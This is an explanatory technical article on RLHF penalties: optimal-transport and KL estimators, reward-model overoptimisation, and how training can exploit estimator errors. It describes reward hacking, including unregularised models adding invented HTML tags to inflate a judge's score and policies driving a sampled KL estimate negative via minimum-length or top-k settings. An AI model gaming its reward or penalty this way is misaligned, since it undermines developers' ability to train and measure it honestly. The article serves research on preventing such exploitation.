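# Can a language model exploit errors in an estimated optimal-transport penalty?

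## What a transport penalty is and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first fine-tune the model on example responses. They then collect people's comparisons between responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt.

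The score is only a proxy reward, a measurable quantity standing in for what people want, and a policy can raise it without getting any better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the examples of long, confident answers that help nobody and of rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. Most RLHF systems therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which training started. Write p for the policy, q for the reference and r for the proxy reward. The objective is then

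J(p) = average of r − β · D(p, q)

where D measures how far p has moved from q, averaged over prompts, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving.

According to Lambert, the most popular choice for D as of 2026 is the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of p's probability to q's. It takes little compute because both models already output the probabilities. Some developers omit the KL term, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works that report better results without it. KL compares the two models one outcome at a time and ignores which outcomes are similar. Na, Na and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* and replace KL with a distance from optimal-transport theory.

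### The transport distance

Their motivating example is a model that is given a picture of a small cat and must choose the next word. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat", "kitten" and "table", and the reference strongly prefers "cat". One trained policy shifts 0.8 of its probability to "kitten", and another shifts the same amount to "table". A reader would call the first change minor and the second a fault. The figures below are invented for illustration.

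| | cat | kitten | table | KL from reference | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy preferring "kitten" | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.19 | 0.16 |
| Policy preferring "table" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.19 | 0.80 |

KL is the same for both policies. The transport distance differs because it depends on a cost c(i, j) for each pair of words, which here is 0.2 between "cat" and "kitten" and 1.0 between "table" and either animal. A transport plan P lists how much probability moves from each word i to each word j. In a valid plan, the amounts leaving each word add up to its probability under the reference, and the amounts arriving at each word add up to its probability under the policy. A plan's total cost is the sum of P(i, j) · c(i, j), and the transport distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the lowest total cost of any valid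 plan. Moving 0.8 from "cat" to "kitten" costs 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while moving it to "table" costs 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80.

A transport penalty is β times this distance. It stays finite even when the reference gives a word no probability, whereas KL can be infinite in that case. It also depends on the costs, which the designer has to choose. The "true" distance here means the value under the costs the designer intended, even if the designer chose them badly.

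Computing that value exactly is the hard part. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, put the work of an exact solution at roughly the cube of the number of points, too much for a full vocabulary at every token of every response. For whole responses nobody can even list the outcomes, only sample them. So training code estimates, in one of several ways:

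- A critic is a network trained to score samples from the two distributions as differently as a slope limit allows, and the gap between the average scores is the estimate.
- Sinkhorn iterations solve a smoothed version of the problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix, which is the method Na and colleagues chose.
- Slices are one-dimensional projections of the data, along which transport is cheap to compute, and the estimate averages over many of them.
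- Distances between embeddings supply the costs when the outcomes are whole texts: an encoder turns each text into a vector. *OTROPE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on existing data, combines such costs with Sinkhorn iterations.

More than one paper now uses a transport term of this sort. *ENIGMA* (2025), for instance, adds a small one to limit how far a language model's internal representations drift during reinforcement learning.

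### Exploitation

The training algorithm only ever works with the estimate. Call it D_est, and call the objective computed from it J_est. Subtracting one objective from the other, the reward cancels and leaves

J_est(p) − J(p) = β · (D(p, q) − D_est(p, q))

The training objective, J_est, exceeds the true objective by β times the amount by which the penalty is underestimated. An optimiser can therefore raise J_est by improving the true objective or by increasing the underestimate. Exploitation occurs when training moves the policy to where the estimated penalty is too low, and J_est rises because of that error. Gradient updates can cause this even if the model doesn't represent the penalty or aim at anything.

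A choice among three policies, with β = 1, makes the arithmetic concrete.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True distance | Estimated distance | True objective | Estimated objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 3 | 4.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |

The estimator is exact for A and B but misses most of the movement in C. C therefore gets by far the highest estimated objective, even though its true objective is the lowest of the three. An estimator could be right on nearly every policy anyone tested and still fail this way, because training seeks out policies with a high estimated objective rather than sampling them at random.

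Increasing β, the obvious remedy, makes matters worse here. At β = 5, the estimated objectives are 0.0 for A, −2.0 for B and 0.5 for C. C still scores highest, although its true objective has dropped to −17. The larger β heavily penalizes B, whose distance is estimated correctly, but only slightly penalizes C, whose distance is underestimated. A overtakes C only when β exceeds about 6.7, and well before that the penalty rules out B, the best choice at the original setting.

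Underestimating the penalty by the same amount for every policy would do no harm, because the ranking would not change. Harm comes from differences in error between policies. Trusting the estimate lowers the true objective by at most β times the amount by which the underestimate for the chosen policy exceeds the underestimate for the truly best policy. At β = 1 that limit is 3.5, and the actual loss is 2.2, from 1.2 for B to −1.0 for C.

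Training can arrive at a policy like C when the proxy reward happens to rise in a direction where the estimator scores the difference between policy and reference as small or zero, so the penalty doesn't counteract the reward. The error is passive in this case, since the policy would have no reason to move in that direction without the reward.

Training can also favor a policy solely because its estimated penalty is lower. For example, a policy D could have the same reward as A, a true distance of 0.6 and an estimated distance of zero. Its estimated objective is 1.0 against A's 0.8, so training prefers it, although its true objective is only 0.4. D's responses are no better than A's by the proxy reward or any other standard, and the policy has changed only in ways that lower the estimated distance. If the estimate is zero at the reference and never negative, a policy can gain this way only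 after it has moved away from the reference and incurred a positive estimated penalty. If the estimate can be negative, a policy can raise its estimated objective just by leaving the reference.

Sampling noise differs from both. An estimate computed from a batch of responses will be too low on some batches and too high on others. This noise slows training and can destabilise it, but if the errors average to zero for every policy, no policy gains a lasting advantage from them. However, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can still produce biased gradients, depending on how the training code uses it, and that this can lead to instability and even collapse. Checking that an estimate is unbiased therefore doesn't establish that the updates are. A biased gradient counts as exploitation only if it moves the policy to where the estimate is too low.

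### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Only underestimates of the penalty inflate the objective, so it matters whether an estimator tends to err low or high. For some estimators, the direction of the error can be proved.

The transport distance has a second definition, equivalent to the one based on the lowest-cost plan. Each outcome gets a score, and the scores of two outcomes may differ by no more than the cost of moving between them. The distance is the largest gap that any such scoring can produce between the policy's average score and the reference's. A critic approximates the scoring that gives the largest gap. If it stays within the limit on score differences, its gap is a lower bound on the true distance, so the penalty is too low whenever its scoring falls short of the best.

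In the three-word vocabulary, suppose a critic scores "kitten" 0.2 and the other two words 0. For the policy that prefers "kitten", the gap is 0.17 − 0.01 = 0.16, which is exactly the true distance. For the policy that prefers "table", the same critic gives 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, but the true distance is 0.80. A critic fitted perfectly to the current policy may therefore assign no penalty to the next one until further training corrects the critic.

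This guarantee of direction applies to the distance between the whole distributions (the population distance). On a finite batch, the estimate can fall above or below the true distance. The guarantee also holds only while the critic stays within the slope limit, known as the Lipschitz constraint, which networks satisfy approximately at best. Zhu and colleagues write that such methods "live or die by Lipschitz control". Na and colleagues mention in a footnote that a critic-based penalty regularised too weakly in their preliminary experiments. An underestimating critic could explain this, but so could a poorly chosen β, and they give no measurements that could separate the two.

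Estimates from transport plans err in the other direction, because they can only overestimate the distance. The distance is the cost of the lowest-cost valid plan, so any valid plan costs at least as much. For example, pairing the words of the reference and the "kitten" policy at random gives a cost of about 0.25, while the true distance is 0.16. When the objective uses this upper bound, J_est can never exceed J, so the policy's true objective value is at least as high as the estimate reached in training.

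*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses an upper bound on the transport cost for imitation learning, where an agent learns to reproduce an expert's recorded behaviour. The agents are simulated robots, not language models. The agent's whole reward comes from the transport cost between its states and actions and the expert's. The optimal plan is unknown until the episode ends, so the method uses a greedy one. Each expert step has a fixed capacity, and the greedy plan matches each new agent step to the nearest expert steps with capacity left. In the paper's small example, the greedy plan has a cost of 7 and the optimal plan has a cost of 5. The greedy plan is valid but can be suboptimal, so its cost is an upper bound on the optimal cost, and the method needs no critic.

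They also checked the bound in runs with 11 demonstrations, using a separate solver to compute the transport distance between the agent's episodes and the expert's data, and found it "empirically tight". The distance fell over training. Compared with a competing method that uses a learned discriminator, it ended lower on four of six tasks, about equal on one and higher on one.

In an ablation relevant to exploitation, Dadashi and colleagues removed the capacity limits, so that every step of the agent could go to its nearest expert step no matter how many others had already gone there. The resulting plan is no longer valid, and its cost becomes a lower bound on the optimal transport cost instead of an upper bound. An agent that hovered around a single expert state would then incur almost no penalty. Performance dropped significantly on three of the tasks, but they did not report whether the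 agents had behaved this way, so the result is consistent with exploitation but does not demonstrate it. It does show that removing the capacity limits is enough to lose the protection of an upper bound. Stopping Sinkhorn iterations early creates a related weakness, because the unfinished plan may not deliver the right probabilities, and its cost is then not guaranteed to bound the optimal cost until a further step corrects the plan.

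*Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective closer to the one at the top of this section. It trains image models, which turn noise into pictures by following a learned velocity field, to maximise a reward while penalising movement away from a reference model. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two models' velocity fields. Multiplied by a constant, it gives an upper bound on the squared transport distance. The constant depends on how sharply one of the two fields varies, and training cannot change it if that field belongs to the frozen reference. Fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3 kept their variety with the penalty, but without it they collapsed into producing nearly identical images at high reward. The plots show this bound rather than the distance itself, so the experiments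 don't establish how much the bound overstates the distance.

Overestimating the penalty can also lower the true objective. Suppose an upper bound put policy B's penalty at 2.0 instead of 0.8. B's estimated objective would fall to zero and training would settle on A, whose true objective is 0.4 lower than B's. The underestimate on C lowered the true objective by 2.2, and the training curve would have shown the change as a gain.

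## Reward-model overoptimisation: a policy that exploits its reward

The proxy reward is also an estimate, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors just as it can exploit errors in a penalty. Measuring this directly is expensive because it requires fresh human judgements of the policy's responses at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a model in place of human judges.

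### The gold-reward experiment

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. It uses this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. It then optimises a language model against each proxy and records the gold score alongside, without using that score in the optimisation.

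They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The kept responses also follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

With both methods the gold score typically rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with two curves:

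Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets the early rate of improvement and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

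These curves imply that mismeasuring the distance could erase the gain from optimisation. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. A developer who meant to stop at this peak, but measured the KL at a quarter of its true value, would therefore lose the whole gain. On the reinforcement-learning curve, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

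As proxy size increased, b fell smoothly with the logarithm of that size. More preference data also helped, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score.

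Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL, but its gold score at that KL was no better. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds, the penalty protects against overoptimisation only by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point.

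### Why selection favours overrated responses

The simplest explanation treats the proxy score as the gold score plus independent noise. Suppose the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, with variances 1 and 0.5. A response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy then scores, on average, only 2 points above average on the gold score, because the gold score accounts for 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, of the proxy's variance. The other point is noise, which averages zero over all responses but is positive on average among those selected for high proxy scores.

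A frozen reward model makes the same error on a response every time the policy produces it, so these errors don't average out over batches the way sampling noise in a penalty does. Training can keep making a response more likely because its score is too high.

Independent normal noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after longer answers stop being better.

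Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to correct this drift by feeding the policy's current internal states to the reward model and retraining a small part of that model at each step. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, this raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% over the reinforcement-learning method they started from. However, the new training pairs come from the responses the reward model scores highest and lowest, so a badly overrated response could enter as the preferred example.

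Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n gives the best achievable win rate when the proxy ranks typical pairs of responses accurately. If n is too large, the method still selects responses that the proxy overrates.

### How much reward a given distance can buy

Gao's curves start out from the idea that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace this with an exact formula. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and averaging under each of the two models gives

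gain in reward = β · [KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, and the formula holds for any distribution of rewards. It shows that square-root scaling does not hold for every reward. But if rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the formula gives a gain of exactly σ · √(2 · KL), so Monteiro Paes and colleagues seem to go too far when they say their formula disproves square-root scaling.

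Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if gold rewards are normally distributed, the gain grows at most like the square root of the KL or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, whichever is smaller. They also repeated the gold-reward experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M.

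Whichever logarithmic form is right, safety improves slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The theory implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, and that a policy allowed to move further risks exploiting the proxy. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference, but didn't train a policy.

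The exact solution also shows that a weaker penalty amplifies errors in the reward. If the proxy overrates a response by 1 point, the best policy multiplies that response's probability by an extra factor of e^(1/β), before rescaling. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Actual training may not reach the theoretical limit. On summarisation and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to it, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, gained much less reward for the same KL. Gao and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it.

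### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small KL can fail completely to limit the gain if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above some threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

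The policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a very high score t to 10/t, which adds at least 10 to the average score. Its KL divergence from the reference is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those probabilities rose. The next table gives this divergence for a heavy tail, where a response from the reference scores above t with probability 1/t³, and a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

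| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the same gain always requires a divergence of about 10 from the reference policy, while with the heavy tail the required divergence goes to zero. If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference earns almost the same gold reward, so its enormous proxy score reflects almost no improvement.

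Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and that the gold reward has no upper limit.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never produce them, and capping the reward rules them out. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for token strings with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of more than 13. Gao's gold scores still fell, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because errors and gold reward are not independent. Heavy tails can therefore cause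 overoptimisation, but they are probably not the usual cause.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made proxy rewards heavy-tailed by raising the magnitude of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. It rose and levelled off under a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio and is therefore much more sensitive to a few huge ratios. They used a penalty coefficient of 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergences they tested are never smaller than KL, so part of the benefit may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

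They list Wasserstein distances among the alternatives still to study, but a penalty based on one can be too weak. Moving a fraction of the probability adds at most that fraction times the largest transport cost. If the transport costs have a maximum, so does the penalty, and a sufficiently extreme reward error will outweigh it even when the code computes the penalty exactly.

### Gradient regularisation as an alternative

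Another approach steers training away from regions where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploited errors tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large change in the proxy reward. If the true reward varies smoothly, such a peak must be an error. They therefore penalise the squared size of the objective's gradient, which favours flat maxima. Approximating the update requires only a second gradient, computed at slightly shifted weights.

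They compared this with a KL penalty on instruction following and grade-school mathematics. For instruction following, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. For mathematics, a small language model with access to the correct answer scored each solution.

| Regularisation | Instructions, 3B model: win rate | Mathematics, 1.5B model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
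| None | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% |

The 1.9% result is a striking case of exploitation, in which unregularised training taught models to add superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags that the judge scored highly. In a run with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient grew just as the true accuracy began to fall, so the gradient's size might serve as a warning.

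Gradient regularisation had a smaller advantage with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on instructions, where it won 29.2% of comparisons and the KL penalty won 27.6%. All the models were small, and the theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, an assumption that text does not meet.

Ackermann and colleagues also concede that the method could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. This matters for a transport penalty because, if the estimator misses a difference between policy and reference entirely, the estimated penalty stays constant as the policy changes in that respect. The error is then flat, so regularising the gradient does not steer training away from it.

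### When the penalty errs as well

A penalty limits how far a policy can go in pursuit of the proxy's mistakes. If the penalty is also wrong, the training objective exceeds the true one by

average of (r − r*) + β · (D − D_est)

where r* is the gold reward. Training can raise this sum without a large error in either part. In the normal-noise example above, the gold score accounted for two thirds of the variance in what training selects on. Add an independent penalty error with variance 0.5, at β = 1, and the true objective accounts for only half, if its own variance is still 1. With heavy tails the pattern changes, because a very large sum of independent errors usually comes from one extreme term, as Kwa and colleagues note. The two errors might not be independent, either. A reward model and an encoder trained on ordinary text could both misjudge the same strange response.

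Under a transport penalty, each unit of probability moved from a reference response x to a response y contributes r(y) − β · c(x, y) to the objective, where r is the reward and c is the transport cost. The best policy therefore replaces each x with the y that maximises this value. An inflated reward and an understated cost for the same y both raise the value, and their effects add.

Suppose the reference always gives one response, β is 1, and two candidates could replace it. The good one has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 0.5, both measured correctly, so its objective is 1.5. The bad one has a gold reward of 1.0 and a true cost of 2.0, but its proxy reward is 1.5 too high and its estimated cost is 1.5 too low.

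| Errors present | Bad response: reward | Bad response: cost | Bad response: objective | Good response: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Reward only | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The bad response trails by 2.5, so a single error of 1.5 would not put it ahead, but the two errors together do. If the reward were the only thing wrong, any β above one third would keep the good response ahead. With both errors, the two responses have the same estimated cost of 0.5, so changing β cannot put the good response back ahead.

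## A KL penalty estimated from samples that could go negative

Training code usually has to estimate the KL penalty too, and one common estimate can be negative even though the KL divergence never is. The objective subtracts the penalty, so a negative estimate increases the reward.

This estimate, which researchers call K1, comes straight from the definition of KL. The code samples a response, takes the logarithm of p/q for each token in it, and adds up the results. A single log-ratio is negative whenever the policy gives the sampled token a lower probability than the reference does. If the tokens come from the policy itself, the positive values outweigh the negative ones on average, and the average equals the KL divergence. If they come from some other distribution s, then

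average of log(p/q) = KL(s, q) − KL(s, p)

KL(s, p) measures how far the policy p is from s, the distribution that produced the text. It is zero when the two are the same, but it can grow without limit, so the estimate has no lower bound.

### Sampling settings that break the estimate

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that the estimated KL penalty can go negative in TRL, its library for training language models with reinforcement learning. TRL's text generator doesn't always sample purely from the policy, and the policy can learn to exploit this to make the estimate negative. The FAQ adds that it can be "much easier to exploit such a bug in the generation" than to learn the reward function.

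One cause is top-k sampling, in which the generator draws only from the k most probable tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the reference gives its two most probable tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The policy lowers these to 0.1 and 0.06 and spreads the remaining probability thinly over thousands of other tokens. The generator still draws the same two tokens in the same proportions, so the text doesn't change, but each token now has a log-ratio of −1.6.

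Padding can have a similar effect. When a batch contains responses of different lengths, the generator fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. If the code counts these tokens in the estimate, the policy can lower its penalty by making padding improbable.

### The minimum-length case

A minimum length can distort the estimate much more. Until a response reaches the minimum, the generator suppresses the end token and samples from the others. Suppose the reference gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at every position, and the policy raises this to 0.99 but leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. Each of the other tokens then has about 1% of its reference probability, so its log-ratio is −4.6. Over 100 tokens the estimate is −460, which adds 23 to the reward at β = 0.05. Once the generator stops suppressing the end token, the policy almost always ends the response,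 and that token lowers the reward by only 0.34.

Those 100 tokens are no different from what the reference would have produced under the same suppression, so the correct penalty based on the text is zero. The KL divergence between the next-token probabilities is about 6.8 at each position. Neither measure justifies a bonus of 23. Raising the end token's probability to 0.9999 would double the bonus, and raising β to 0.5 would multiply it by ten.

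One version of the FAQ reverses the direction. It says the policy gives the end token a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones, which would make the log-ratios slightly positive. A user quotes the correct wording in *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a Hugging Face forum thread.

The usual training curve could hide the problem. In the documentation for Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the main measure of progress is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, which should keep rising if training works. Here it would rise by almost 23 even if the score did not change. A developer who plotted the KL estimate separately would see it fall below zero and know it was wrong, but the plot would not reveal the error this way if the estimate were much too low but still positive.

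Automatic adjustment of β wouldn't help either. Lambert describes a controller from early RLHF work that raises β when the estimated KL is above a target and lowers it when the estimate is below. A negative estimate is always below the target, so the controller would keep lowering β, however far the policy had moved. This would shrink the bonus per unit of error, but it would also weaken any restraint on the policy.

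### Repairing the estimate

Hugging Face recommends turning off the minimum length, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling (which also excludes improbable tokens), and reports that this usually prevents the problem. Developers should also mask padding to keep it out of the calculation. TRL can subtract a fixed amount from the score of any response that lacks an end token, which encourages complete responses without altering the sampling. If the generator has to suppress a token, the code could suppress it in both models before computing the log-ratios. In the minimum-length example, the two distributions would then match, and the estimate for the first 100 tokens would be zero.

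Another repair is to use an estimator that can't be negative. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compares K1 with two such estimators, known as K2 and K3. K2 is half the squared log-ratio. It is biased but has a smaller error than K1 when there are few samples. K3 adds q/p − 1 to the log-ratio. Under pure sampling the added term averages zero, so K3 is unbiased, and it usually varies less than K1. The next table shows all three estimates for the 100 suppressed positions.

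| Estimator | Formula | Estimate per token | Change in reward at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | log(p/q) | −4.6 | +23 |
| K2 | ½ · (log(p/q))² | 10.6 | −53 |
| K3 | log(p/q) + q/p − 1 | 94.4 | −472 |

K2 and K3 turn the bonus into a penalty, but the penalty is still wrong because the tokens don't come from the policy, and it can be too low. Suppose the policy raises the end token's probability only from 0.001 to 0.1. The KL divergence at each position is then 0.37, but K3 gives 0.006. The penalty term would no longer reward this change, but it would hardly discourage it if the proxy reward favoured it.

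*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the KL divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions, which include the end token even when the generator cannot draw it. The result is never negative because KL divergence cannot be, but some transport penalties computed from next-token distributions can still be negative at individual tokens.

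### Correct values with wrong gradients

Replacing K1 also changes the gradient, sometimes for the worse. The KL divergence changes with the policy because the log-ratios change and because the policy changes how often it produces each response. Code that differentiates the estimate as part of the loss captures only the change in the estimate's value on the sampled tokens, while code that subtracts the estimate from the reward captures only the change in how often each response is produced. Tang and Munos show that an unbiased estimate can therefore produce a biased gradient.

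With K1 in the loss, the average gradient is zero under pure sampling, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. In a small experiment by Tang and Munos, the KL divergence rose over time, probably through random drift. K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(q, p), which leads to a different best policy when there is a reward. K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though its estimate of the KL divergence is biased. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusions about all three.

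*A Comedy of Estimators* tests K1 and K3 in both places by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. The reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best results |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
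| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Reversed KL, token by token | Stable, with weaker results |

For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. For Llama, the larger gain was on mathematics. Both configurations are in common use. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO puts K3 in the loss, while RLOO and REINFORCE++ put K1 in the reward. The configuration with the best results therefore uses the estimator that can go negative, which makes pure sampling more important.

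Using K3 in the reward can push a policy away from its reference. For a single choice of token, the average update follows the gradient of KL(p, q) − KL(q, p), which has no lower bound. K3 is large on a token that is much rarer under the policy than under the reference, so the update makes that token rarer still. The estimate then also tends to be too low. If the reference divides its probability equally between two tokens and the policy almost never chooses one of them, the KL divergence is 0.69, but K3 gives 0.19 on nearly every sample. Extremely rare samples with enormous values bring the average up to 0.69. This may have contributed to the collapses, which *A Comedy of Estimators* attributes to high bias and variance.

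Some developers have corrected the gradient without giving up K3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that generated the samples. This restores the missing part of the gradient, because the ratio changes with the current policy. The uncorrected gradient is especially inaccurate for tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another method, from the training library verl, that reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient.

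Whether K1 is in the loss or the reward also affects whether training would lead to the minimum-length exploit. With K1 in the loss, each update lowers the probability of the sampled tokens. These changes cancel on average under pure sampling, but if the generator suppresses the end token, they don't, and the end token steadily gains probability. With K1 in the reward, as in the FAQ's formula, the updates don't have this effect, because they raise or lower the probability of sampled tokens according to the reward that followed, and the end token is never sampled. The policy might still reach the exploit indirectly, for instance by favouring wordings after which the end token is likely. Hugging Face's statement that the exploit can be easier than learning the reward is therefore more convincing for K1 in the loss than for the FAQ's setup.

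### Reported runs with negative estimates

The FAQ doesn't cite a training run in which a policy learned to exploit the penalty. Two reports describe strongly negative KL estimates during training, but neither shows that exploitation caused them.

In *Unstable PPO training*, another thread on the Hugging Face forum, a user describes a TRL run that rewarded a language model for answering questions from a given text. The KL estimate reached −5,529.82, and the run then failed with invalid numbers. TRL displayed a warning that incorrect generation settings sometimes cause negative estimates. The user tried several changes, including setting a minimum length, which is one of the causes listed in the FAQ. None of them prevented the failure, though a lower learning rate delayed it. TRL also showed that the average ratio of new to old token probabilities had passed two quadrillion, when its limit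 was 10. The thread doesn't establish the cause, and a numerical fault could explain such extreme figures at least as well as a learned exploit.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers trained a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several steps, to solve Sudoku puzzles. With K1 in the loss, the reward rose at first and then collapsed to zero. The KL estimate fell far below zero and the gradient grew uncontrollably. With K2, training was stable and reached the highest reward. K3 produced occasional extreme spikes, and the reward stayed low.

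Ou and colleagues attribute the K1 collapse to the penalty's gradient being zero on average, which left the policy free to drift. That explanation is exact only if the code uses the true probability of each response. For a diffusion model, that probability takes too much computation to calculate, so they used a lower bound on its logarithm. With this bound, the penalty's gradient is no longer zero on average. It pushes training towards making the bound less accurate for the policy, which lowers the penalty without bringing the policy closer to the reference.

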